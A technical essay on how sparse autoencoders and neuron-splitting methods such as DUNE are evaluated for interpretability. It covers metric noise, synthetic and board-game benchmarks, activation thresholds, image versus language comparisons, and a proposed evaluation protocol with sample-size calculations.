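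The test used 16 directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time and the same 100-to-1 amplification in every case. The only difference between cases was whether the sparse concepts existed before or after the amplification. The table shows the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions.

| Where the concepts are sparse | SAE trained with the amplification | SAE trained without it |
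|---|---|---|
| Before the amplification | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| After the amplification | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Each method does better on data that suits it. A researcher who generated only the first kind of data would conclude that removing the amplification is a large improvement, while using only the second kind would lead to the opposite conclusion. Nobody knows which row applies to a real model.

Xiao and Wilson also tried to predict which method would perform better. On new synthetic data, their prediction had the right sign in all 36 comparisons. On real language models, a predictor of this kind did worse than assuming no difference when the task was to detect labels such as the emotion in a text. In all 18 real-model settings, the best single latent of the SAEs trained without the amplification was also worse on average at detecting labels than the best single coordinate of the untransformed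 data. The AUC gap ranged from almost nothing to 0.18, even though these SAEs had consistently improved one measure of reconstruction.

Synthetic tests let researchers change one property of the data at a time, which helps them find and explain faults in a metric or method. But these tests are a poor basis for choosing a method for a particular language model.

### Board games

Models that play board games are a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary text. They are real networks with learned representations, but the state of the board is known at every move, so an evaluator can check whether a latent is active exactly when, for example, a knight is on F3.

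In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used chess and Othello models to evaluate SAEs in this way. Heap and colleagues report that the SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights. Autointerp failed to show this difference on the larger Pythia models.

The contrast may come from the tests, the data, or both. The chess test compares latents with facts that the model must compute from the moves, whereas a latent can score well on autointerp by matching any pattern that someone can describe, including the identity of one token. A test with known answers might therefore separate trained and random language models as well. Heap and colleagues point to the data. In language, a useful concept is often a rare word, whose identity even a random network preserves. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, and no single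 move in the input represents it. Separating the two explanations would require a test with known answers on text.

Makelov and colleagues proposed comparing an SAE with a supervised dictionary. This comes closest to a test with known answers, although the answers are the researchers' own account of how the model does the task.

The board concepts that evaluators test for are also only the ones a person would list. A model could represent the position relative to the player whose turn it is, and an evaluator who checked for "white knight" would then judge a latent that tracked "my knight" to be wrong. This problem is easier to handle in board games than in text because there are few enough sensible descriptions to try them all.

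### Changing the labels on purpose

Explanation scores need testing because a score might not fall when the explanation gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposed two sanity checks. One removes many of the labels that mark where a concept is present, and the other adds labels where it is absent. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases, but the paper found that many common metrics don't.

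Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and a perfect explanation matches exactly those 100. An explanation that is too narrow matches only 50 of them, while one that is too broad matches all 100 plus another 100 chosen at random.

| Metric | Perfect | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy on all passages | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
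| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 100% | 75% | about 99.5% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall doesn't detect extra labels, precision doesn't detect lost ones, and accuracy on all passages barely changes with either, because the unit is inactive on 99% of them.

The balanced test set matters most here because detection scores usually rely on one. It hides most false alarms, as it did with the vague explanation of the Korean and HTTP neuron. The set includes only 100 of the 9,900 non-activating passages, so the broad explanation makes about one mistake. F1 and correlation fall clearly in both cases, but only if the evaluator computes them on text in which the unit activates as rarely as it does in ordinary use.

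A partial remedy is to choose non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones, so a broad explanation has more chances to be wrong. Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement, because neither penalises an explanation that joins unrelated concepts with "or".

### Five requirements for a benchmark

Chanin audited six of SAEBench's quality scores against five requirements:

1. The score rises with the true quality of the SAE, where researchers can compute that quality.
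2. It goes up as an SAE trains.
3. It hardly changes when the evaluator repeats the test on the same SAE with a new random seed.
4. It separates different SAEs by much more than it fluctuates.
5. It ranks SAEs in the same order when the evaluator changes a setting that should not matter.

A metric can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a score that gave every SAE the same value would have no noise, but it wouldn't meet the first two.

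To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs came from the test.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 data sets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 data sets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
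| Probing, 5 data sets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing, 5 data sets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
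| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is the smallest score gap between two SAEs that an evaluator should trust after testing each one once. If each score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. If s were known, 95% confidence would require a gap of 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. But five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which raises the required gap to 3.93s. For autointerp, s is 0.004 and the required gap is 0.016, so a score of 0.845 is not reliably better than 0.835.

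Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin says it falls to about 1.6s with three runs per SAE and 1.0s with five, but his formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s. For autointerp, the thresholds would be about 0.009 and 0.006.

The same arithmetic applies to the random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues measured autointerp once per version, on 200 latents instead of the 1,000 that Chanin used here. In the runs where Chanin also used 200 latents, the trained SAE's standard deviation was 0.010, which would put the threshold at about 0.04 or higher. If the noise in Korznikov and colleagues' measurements was similar, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is too small to show that the trained SAE is better, but it doesn't show that the two are equal either.

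RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each vary by almost 0.02 between runs, but their average, the overall disentanglement score, varies by only 0.001. The errors in the two scores must nearly cancel, probably because a run that copies more latents changes the target fact more often but also disturbs more of the other facts.

These thresholds cover only the randomness within one fixed test, not the effect of changing the corpus or explainer, which can matter far more, or of retraining the SAE. Noise differed by up to a factor of about two between the four SAEs that Chanin examined, so the thresholds are only approximate for other SAEs.

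### Scores that get worse as the SAE gets better

To test the second and fourth requirements, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training progressed, so less trained SAEs scored higher. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

SynthSAEBench gave a second test, since the true quality of its SAEs is known. The table shows the rank correlation, across 35 SAEs, between each score and how well the SAEs match the true directions.

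| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, concepts that combine several true ones (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Probing scores correlated with quality at every setting. SCR scores did too at their standard setting, but the correlation reversed when the evaluator removed more latents. Even at the standard setting, a perfect dictionary built from the true answers had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores were unrelated to quality at their standard setting of 10 latents.

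The evidence against both scores includes the decline during training, which occurred on a real language model, as well as results from synthetic data. The synthetic results are less stable. When Chanin changed how often the concepts occur or how much their strength varies, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each figure comes from only five SAEs.

Probing on the 113 data sets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled did best overall. On the four different SAEs, the gaps between its average scores were five to seven times as large as its fluctuations during training. The ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, 2.6 for RAVEL's disentanglement score and 1.8 for autointerp. Having more data sets probably helps because the quirks of any one matter less. The test also tunes each probe by cross-validation, which makes the result less sensitive to how the evaluator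 trains the probes.

However, good probing scores can hide differences between good SAEs. On the synthetic data, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 when the probe used 16 latents to detect a single concept, although the average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The shuffled decoder also showed that probing does not measure the directions that latents write.

Similar SAEs were much harder to separate. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished between the variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, two of the scores from the 113 data sets, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For several others, including probing with one latent on five data sets, a different variant scored best with each training seed. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings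 was also lower, at 0.08 for these variants compared with 0.44 for the four dissimilar SAEs.

Autointerp and RAVEL cannot be checked on synthetic data, where the dictionary's quality is known, because synthetic concepts have no names and there is no language model to edit. The most widely used score for text passes the tests for noise and for improvement during training, but nobody has used synthetic data to show that it rises with the dictionary's accuracy.

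### Different seeds, different latents

Training an SAE twice on the same data can also give different units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs, which reconstruct better, were less consistent across seeds than older ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful decomposition of a layer, not a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

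The disagreement may be less serious than it sounds, because two SAEs can find the same plane in a model's activation space but describe it with different directions. Suppose one SAE uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses the two diagonals. Each direction in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its closest match in the second, so a cut-off of 0.8 would count no shared latents.

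In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in a new run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that reappeared across runs. An evaluator can therefore report each latent's stability and give more weight to the latents that recur.

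Agreement between seeds also needs a random baseline, because among many directions some will match by chance. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) therefore compares dictionaries trained from different seeds with random dictionaries. In short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged while agreement between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised agreement between directions, but agreement between activations lagged behind.

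Latents with matching directions can also differ in their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) paired latents from different runs on DINOv2 and tested whether an edit had the same effect on the output in both. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with SAEs using a direction-matching score that doesn't include such a test, so the score can't show whether the matched units do the same thing in the model.

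## One method scored on both image and language models

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on image backbones and two small language models. Their experiments come closest to a direct comparison between the two kinds of model, but the image and text evaluations share only one measure, reconstruction R².

### The language experiments

DUNE split the output units of MLP layers 16 and 13 in Gemma 3 270M and layer 21 in Qwen3 0.6B. These units are the numbers an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and the DINOv2 units came from the same type of layer. In Gemma's layer 16, DUNE turned 640 units into about 16,400 subunits, an expansion factor of 25.7, compared with 8 in the main image experiment. The algorithm was the same, but the minimum cluster size was 250 instances instead of 1,000, which tends to produce more subunits per neuron.

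For comparison, they scored the original units and four types of SAE trained at factor 25. They picked the four types that did best on DINOv2, which may not be the best four for text. For Gemma, they also scored published SAEs and transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2, with nearly the same width and at three levels of sparsity.

Each monosemanticity score covers up to 1,000 units and uses passages from the same two million tokens of the Pile. Gemma 3 12B wrote the explanations and was the judge for the autointerp and intruder scores. Llama 3.1 8B predicted activations for the simulation score, and MiniLM, a small text encoder, supplied the embedding score. The team built each decomposition once and repeated only the evaluation, so the standard deviations do not include differences between training runs.

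### Scores under the standard rules

Each cell gives the scores of the original units, DUNE and the best rival, all multiplied by 100.

| Score | Gemma, layer 16 | Gemma, layer 13 | Qwen, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 62.1 / 75.9 / 80.7 | 63.4 / 74.8 / 81.9 | 64.5 / 74.4 / 78.3 |
| Intruder | 20.3 / 20.8 / 32.3 | 20.5 / 21.6 / 34.1 | 21.6 / 22.6 / 25.9 |
| Embedding | 66.9 / 69.5 / 84.7 | 71.7 / 74.7 / 83.0 | 69.8 / 68.5 / 60.1 |
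| Simulation | 1.5 / 8.3 / 7.0 | 2.0 / 8.1 / 10.1 | 0.0 / 4.9 / 7.1 |

The best competing method varies by row. On Gemma, it is the sparsest transcoder for the first three scores, though the BatchTopK SAE ties with it on autointerp in layer 16. For simulation, it is the BatchTopK SAE.

DUNE raised the autointerp score by 10 to 14 points in every layer, but at least one rival method scored higher in each. A polysemantic neuron can also score high. Neuron 543 in Gemma's layer 16 scored 93 with the explanation "mathematical limits and infinity", yet passages about a chicken-and-waffle restaurant and a no-fly list also activate it. DUNE split it into 24 subunits, and the six that the evaluation sampled respond to wailing, sports statistics, measurements, class definitions in code, copyright notices and mathematical notation. The autointerp score would improve only if these subunits averaged more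 than 93.

The intruder scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing. If the judge recognises the intruder in a fraction c of the tests and guesses in the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)/5. In layer 16, c is about 1% for DUNE and 15% for the best transcoder. The judge may be partly responsible for the low scores. Paulo and Belrose found that a weak judge can score far below people on this test, and they did not compare Gemma 3 12B with people, so its reliability here is unknown.

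On Qwen, the original neurons have the best embedding score, followed by DUNE at 68.5 and the four SAEs at between 58 and 60. However, every method raised the autointerp score on the same layer, so the embedding score is probably measuring something other than the units' coherence here, such as how similar whole passages are in topic.

DUNE has the highest simulation score in Gemma's layer 16, but three SAEs score higher in layer 13 and one does on Qwen. Even DUNE's best score, 8.3, is a correlation of 0.083, so the predictions account for less than 1% of the variance in activation. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model for this task, which may explain why every method scored so low.

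DUNE's reconstruction was exact in all three layers, and its KL divergence rounded to zero. The sparsest transcoder, which was the best of the other methods on three scores in layer 13, had a KL divergence of 0.26 in that layer. On text, too, explained variance is a poor guide to how much the predictions change. In layer 16, the BatchTopK SAE explained 94% of the variance and had a divergence of 0.096, while the densest transcoder explained only 68% but had a lower divergence, 0.060.

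### Why a low threshold penalises dense units

The standard autointerp rule counts a unit as active when its activation exceeds 1% of its highest observed value. In the standard intruder and embedding tests, the comparison passages must not activate the unit at all. These rules suit SAE latents better than DUNE's subunits, which are rarely exactly zero.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 passages in a corpus are recipes. An SAE latent has activations between 8 and 10 on the recipes and zero on everything else. A DUNE subunit responds just as strongly to the recipes, but its activations are also between 0.2 and 1 on 300 other passages with nothing in common, and at or below zero on the remaining 680. Both units have a maximum activation of 10 and the explanation "recipes", and the judge receives equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

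1. At a threshold of 1%, any activation above 0.1 counts, so 320 passages are active for the subunit.
2. Only 20 of the 320 are recipes. A judge who applies the explanation perfectly finds 6% of the active passages and rejects all the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 53%.
3. At a threshold of 25%, only activations above 2.5 count. The 20 recipes are the only active passages, and accuracy rises to 100%.
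4. The SAE latent scores 100% at both thresholds.

The subunit can score even lower on the intruder test. Paulo and Belrose draw the activating passages in each test from one tenth of the unit's activation range, then average the scores across all ten tenths. The subunit's strongest tenth contains all 20 recipes, and the other nine contain only the unrelated passages. Even if the judge is always right on the strongest tenth, it can only guess on the rest, with 20% accuracy, so the average is (100 + 9 × 20)/10, or 28%.

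The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs also score lower when more of their latents are active. In layer 16, the autointerp score fell from 77.3 for the sparsest SAE to 71.7 for the densest, the intruder score from 29.1 to 23.7, and the embedding score from 82.8 to 75.6. The transcoders show the same pattern. The simulation score, which uses no threshold, changed by less than one point in both families. Denser dictionaries may be less monosemantic, but the stable simulation scores suggest that the scoring rule accounts for part of the drop.

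Weak activations affect image scores too. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs on image embeddings and measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. They calculated it both with all activations weighted equally and with stronger activations weighted more. The table shows the results for a vision transformer trained with labels.

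| Latents active per image | Every activation equal | Weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.244 | 0.417 |
| 64 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| 128 | 0.065 | 0.224 |

Weighting multiplies the purity by 1.7 with 32 active latents and by 3.4 with 128. The more latents are active, the more the score depends on how the evaluator treats weak activations.

### Correcting a bias or hiding weak responses

Bağcı and colleagues repeated their Gemma layer-16 tests with thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% of each unit's maximum. At 25%, DUNE's autointerp score rose from 75.9 to 85.5, higher than any other method at that threshold. At 75%, its intruder score rose from 20.8 to 38.3, still below the BatchTopK SAE's 42.6. Its embedding score rose from 69.5 to 77.3 but stayed below those of the strongest rivals. (Their discussion gives 69.5 as the original model's score, but their table shows that it is DUNE's under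 the standard rule.)

These increases would be a fair correction if DUNE's weak activations were meaningless, as in the recipe example. But suppose the 300 other passages are all legal contracts, each with an activation of 2. The subunit then responds to two topics, but a threshold of 25% still gives it a perfect score. In the intruder test, a contract could serve as the passage that does "not" activate the unit, which makes the test easier. The threshold removes both noise and a weaker second concept. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check separately whether the weakly activating passages have anything in common.

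DUNE's subunits share any weight that no cluster dominates, so each one responds weakly to the others' concepts. This is a reason to expect leftover concepts and not just noise. In the earlier example of a neuron with weights (2, 3, 1), one subunit's response to the other concept was 20% of its response to its own. That weaker response would count as active at a threshold of 1% but not at 25%.

A higher threshold also makes the test easier for other methods. Between the standard rule and the 75% threshold, DUNE's intruder score rose by 17.5 points and the BatchTopK SAE's by about 15. The gap between them narrowed only from 7.0 to 4.3 points, so most of DUNE's gain is not specific to dense units. The scored units can also change, because the evaluation selects eligible units separately at each threshold.

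Another problem with combining the higher scores with DUNE's exact reconstruction is that the scores at 25% exclude weak activations, while the reconstruction includes them. Suppose a neuron has 24 subunits, and on some token one has an activation of 3 while the other 23 have 0.1 each. The neuron's activation is 5.3, and the weak subunits supply 43% of it. A TopK SAE sets its weak latents to zero before reconstructing, so its R² reflects the error from dropping them. For a like-for-like comparison, an evaluator would set DUNE's activations below the threshold to zero before measuring R² and KL divergence. Bağcı and colleagues instead plot the higher scores against the reconstruction from all the activations.

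The 1% rule therefore seems too strict for dense units, but the 85.5 score covers only DUNE's strong responses, so it is not the score of the subunits that reproduce the model exactly.

Training can sometimes reduce weak responses so that they don't have to be ignored. One penalty that Jacquier and colleagues tested pushes activations outside the top k towards zero. With 32 active latents on the vision transformer, it raised unweighted purity from 0.244 to 0.384 without lowering R². DUNE could not suppress weak activations this way without giving up its exact sum.

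### Comparing the image and text results

SIM@1 for images and the simulation score for text are the most similar monosemanticity scores in the two evaluations, since both correlate a unit's real activations with those predicted from a description. Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 evaluation methods from vision and language into a single framework, where these two scores use the same kind of metric but get their predictions from different models, one predicting activations for whole images and the other for single tokens. Correlation was one of five metrics, out of 18, that passed the team's checks with missing and extra labels on both image and language models.

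On DINOv2, DUNE raised SIM@1 from 10.5 to 34.1. In Gemma's layer 16, it raised the simulation score from 1.5 to 8.3. The best SAE also scored lower on text, dropping from 33.0 to 7.0, so DUNE's lower score there doesn't show that it works less well on text. It is safer to compare DUNE with its rivals on each model. DUNE was narrowly ahead on DINOv2 and ahead in one of the three language-model layers.

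Bağcı and colleagues suggest that thresholds matter more on text than on images, because DUNE did well on SIM@1 even though that score includes weaker activations. But none of their image scores uses an activation threshold, so this is not a direct comparison. Correlation also gives large activations more influence, so SIM@1 can be high even when many weak responses are meaningless.

DUNE may also be weak at low thresholds on text because it inferred the concepts from only the strongest one in 20,000 tokens, compared with one in six on DINOv2. In a two-million-token evaluation corpus, that is about 100 tokens per unit, so most of the activations counted at the 1% threshold are much weaker than any DUNE used to find its clusters.

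The image results were convincing partly because a random split of the weights brought little improvement. Bağcı and colleagues report no random split for the language models, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point autointerp gain in layer 16 comes from finding concepts. Chanin's fully random SAE scored 69 on SAEBench's autointerp test, higher than the 62 that Gemma's original neurons scored here, although Chanin used a different model.

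They also did not edit Gemma's or Qwen's subunits to see how the output changed, but they did run such a test on LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that writes captions for images. They showed the model a picture of a cake, asked whether there was a cake, and used gradients to find the subunits that favoured "Yes" over "No". They then suppressed those subunits and checked whether the caption still mentioned the cake and the other objects in the picture.

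They repeated this for 2,955 pairs of images and objects. The table shows each method at the setting with the highest product of the two rates.

| Edited units | Captions without the target | Other objects kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55% | 41% | 23% |
| Best SAE (Matching Pursuit) | 53% | 60% | 32% |
| DUNE | 69% | 56% | 39% |

DUNE did best by this measure, with the selected subunits set to zero. The team chose the best of 45 settings for each method using the same images that produced the scores, so all three methods' rates are probably somewhat too high. Still, the result is evidence that DUNE's subunits can control a model's written output, at least for visible objects.

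### Neuron embeddings

Foote proposed a measure of polysemanticity that works the same way for any model with MLP layers. Each example that activates a neuron has a neuron embedding, which is the same quantity as DUNE's contribution vector before scaling. Foote computes the cosine distance between the embeddings of every pair of activating examples and merges nearby examples into clusters, with a distance cut-off of 0.5. The number of clusters and the distances within and between them indicate how polysemantic the neuron is.

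For GPT-2 small, Foote used examples that activated a neuron to at least 75% of its maximum. He kept the first 100 he found instead of the strongest 100, to capture more variety. The examples for one neuron in the seventh layer formed six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events, so the number of clusters can exceed the number of unrelated concepts. The 75% cut-off also excludes concepts that activate the neuron only moderately.

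The image experiment used a very small network that classifies handwritten digits. Foote trained two SAEs on its 64 hidden neurons, one with an added penalty for latents whose neuron embeddings were far apart.

| Measure | Standard SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between a latent's examples | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Latents active per image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Latents that never activate | 23.8% | 3.7% |
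| Accuracy lost, in points | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The shorter distance is weak evidence of monosemanticity, because the penalty trains the SAE to reduce that distance. The experiment does show that an SAE can score better on this measure while becoming less sparse and less faithful.

The distances from the two experiments are not comparable, even though both are 0.21. The GPT-2 figure is the typical distance within the clusters Foote made from each original neuron's examples, while the digits figure was calculated for SAE latents with all their examples together. A valid comparison would apply the same calculation to the same type of unit in both models.

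### One scoring procedure for both kinds of input

Some vision-language models process image patches and words with the same neurons, so an evaluator can compare the two inputs within one network. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this for LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5 in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image-and-text samples that activated it most, and they classified the neuron as visual, text or multimodal. One multimodal neuron responded to doughnuts in a picture and to the word "doughnuts" in its description.

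GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a simulator used it to predict the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Scores for visual and text neurons are not directly comparable because the simulators differed. GPT-4o predicted activations on text, but it could not locate objects precisely enough in images. Xu and colleagues therefore used Grounded SAM 2, which outlines the objects that match a description, and assigned 1 to every patch inside the outline and 0 to the rest. These binary predictions cannot match differences in activation strength among the active patches. The study also scored only the original neurons, so it doesn't show whether splitting them helps more for images or text.

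*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* turns images into text, so it doesn't need a separate image simulator. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model explains an SAE latent from the captions and activations of five strongly activating images. The same or another language model then predicts the latent's activation on every patch of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, as in simulation on text.

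Across SAEs for DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained transformer, the standard image metrics did not correlate with this score or with one another. So an image method that does best on the MonoSemanticity Score might not do best on a simulation score like the one for text. But the captions add a source of error that text does not have, and patch size strongly affects the quality of the explanations.

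## Putting together an evaluation for a language model

A research group with a new method for splitting neurons needs several tests, because each score can miss failures that another would catch. Korznikov and colleagues offer a short protocol for SAEs, in which a group trains three partly random versions alongside the new SAE and scores all four on the metrics that support its claim, using several seeds where possible. The group then interprets the gaps between the new SAE and the others separately for each metric, rather than giving one verdict. Adapting this protocol to splitting methods requires different baselines and rules for choosing text and units.

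### Fixing the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues set out what counts as evidence for four kinds of claim about a unit.

| Claim | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A description fits the unit | It predicts activity on unseen passages | It also handles near misses and doesn't fit similar units |
| The unit predicts a property | It beats a relevant baseline on held-out data | It works on new kinds of text, against baselines with the same labels |
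| The unit plays a role in the model's computation | An edit has the predicted effect | The effect survives controls for reconstruction error and other routes |
| The unit helps to control a task | It beats a baseline, with side effects checked | All methods get equal tuning, and the effect lasts |

A claim of disentanglement is closest to the first row, but it is also a comparison. A testable version would be that, on held-out text, the method's subunits respond to a single concept more often than the parts of a random split do, and the model's predictions stay the same.

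The group should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter, such as 0.05 on the intruder test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds before testing. If the whole confidence interval for the difference between two methods lies inside the bounds, the group can call them practically equal. A non-significant difference alone would not justify that.

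### Choosing text and units

A group evaluating a language model needs separate sets of text for building the decomposition, for writing explanations and tuning prompts, and for computing the final scores. The text used for the final scores should include at least one kind not used in the earlier steps, such as code or novels, because the corpus and the passages sampled from it can change scores more than the method does.

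The scoring text must also be long enough to contain enough activating passages for each unit. An intruder test that draws four passages from each tenth of a unit's activation range needs at least 40. A unit active on one token in 100,000 has only about 20 active tokens in a two-million-token corpus, the size that Bağcı and colleagues used. The group should report how many units it excludes for this reason, since rare units may differ from common ones.

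A random number generator should pick the units before anyone looks at them, and every score should use the same units. Sampling directly from all subunits suits a claim about the typical subunit, but it counts a neuron with 24 subunits 24 times as much as an unsplit one. For a claim about the typical neuron, the group should sample neurons first and then one subunit from each.

### Combining four measurements

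| Measurement | Suitable form | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based score | Detection at several thresholds, with simulation on a smaller sample | Nobody can describe the unit |
| Explanation-free score | Intruder test with difficult intruders | The description is a list of unrelated concepts |
| Causal test | Switch off one subunit and measure the effect on different texts | The subunits don't separate the neuron's effects |
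| Next-token KL divergence | Replace the whole layer with the decomposition | The decomposition damages the model |

The first two scores should appear separately for strong, medium and weak activations, because an average can hide a second concept that activates the unit weakly.

**Explanation-based score.** Detection makes a large sample affordable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that switching from simulation with GPT-4 to detection with open models cut costs about 150-fold. Simulation is still useful on a smaller sample because it needs no threshold.

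The judge should not be able to succeed without the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a fuzzing test stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. All 20 activating passages were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so it was always at the ninth token. There were only five non-activating passages, so a judge could be right 80% of the time by approving every passage. The position of the marks might provide another clue. Comparing versions of a pipeline won't reveal a clue that they all contain.

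A simple control is to score the same passages with an explanation written for another unit. If the judge scores 0.75 with the right explanation and 0.68 with the wrong one, only 0.07 of the score comes from having the right explanation.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) also checks an explanation by having a language model write five texts that should activate the unit and five that should not, then comparing the unit's average peak activation on the two sets. This can expose vague explanations. If a neuron responds to Korean text and HTTP requests but its explanation is "foreign or technical text", many texts written from that explanation would fail to activate it.

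For the explanation-free score, some intruders should contain the same highlighted token as the other passages, so that the judge has to consider the context. The group should also compare its judge with people, as Paulo and Belrose did on 56 latents in the preprint of their intruder study. Two people's scores correlated at 0.87 on 40 latents, though with only three to five questions per latent. Repeating the main comparison would take one person about 840 questions, or seven hours at half a minute each.

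A neuron's subunits add up to its activation, so a change to any of them reaches the rest of the model in the same way. They differ only in when they are active, so a causal test should check whether switching off a subunit affects the model on text about its own concept but not on text about the neuron's other concepts.

In the earlier example of a neuron with incoming weights (2, 3, 1), the first subunit supplied 2.5 of the neuron's activation of 3 on the first concept and 0.5 of its activation of 4 on the second. Switching off that subunit removes 83% of the activation on the first concept and 12.5% on the second. If the group had instead split the neuron by halving every weight, switching off either half would remove 50% on both. The group can use KL divergence to measure the resulting change in the model's predictions on text for each concept.

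Lamsiyah and colleagues list controls for such edits:

- An edit that changes nothing should leave the predictions alone.
- An unrelated edit of the same size shows how much any disturbance would matter.
- Replacement values taken from real text keep the model closer to its normal range than arbitrary ones.
- Measurements on other tasks reveal side effects.

For a method whose parts sum exactly to the original, **next-token KL** only checks that the code works, while for an SAE it measures how much reconstruction error changes the model's predictions. Low KL is not evidence of meaningful units in either case, since Korznikov and colleagues found similar values for trained and partly random SAEs. If the other scores ignore weak activations, the group should also measure KL with those activations set to zero.

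### Baselines and repetition

Comparing the split neurons with the original ones shows whether splitting helped at all. Comparing them with a random split, in which each neuron has as many parts as the method gave it, shows whether the method's way of dividing the weights mattered. Applying the method to a model with random weights shows how much of the score depends on what the model learned.

The group should also compare two random samples of units from the same decomposition. A clear gap between them would point to a fault in the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

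Each repeat of the evaluation has to redo the decomposition as well as the scoring, though Bağcı and colleagues lacked the resources to do this for their language models. For a method like DUNE, which has no random starting point, a new run should use a different sample of text.

The computing time and expense are moderate for a research group. A DUNE run on DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, although Bağcı and colleagues describe the code as unoptimised. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE, so their protocol with three seeds would take 4 × 3 × 12 = 144 hours. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimate that detection on 100,000 latents costs $5,500, or about $55 per 1,000. At that rate, scoring 1,000 units three times for the new method and each of three baselines would cost about $660.

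### A worked comparison

Suppose the group asks one intruder question about each of 1,000 units per method. The judge is right on 26% of the questions for the new method and 21% for a random split. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000) = 0.0189.

The gap of 0.05 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.013 to 0.087.

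To plan the sample size, the group can use

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.05² ≈ 1,120 units per method.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. With 1,000 units, the chance is about 75%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses this kind of two-proportion approximation.

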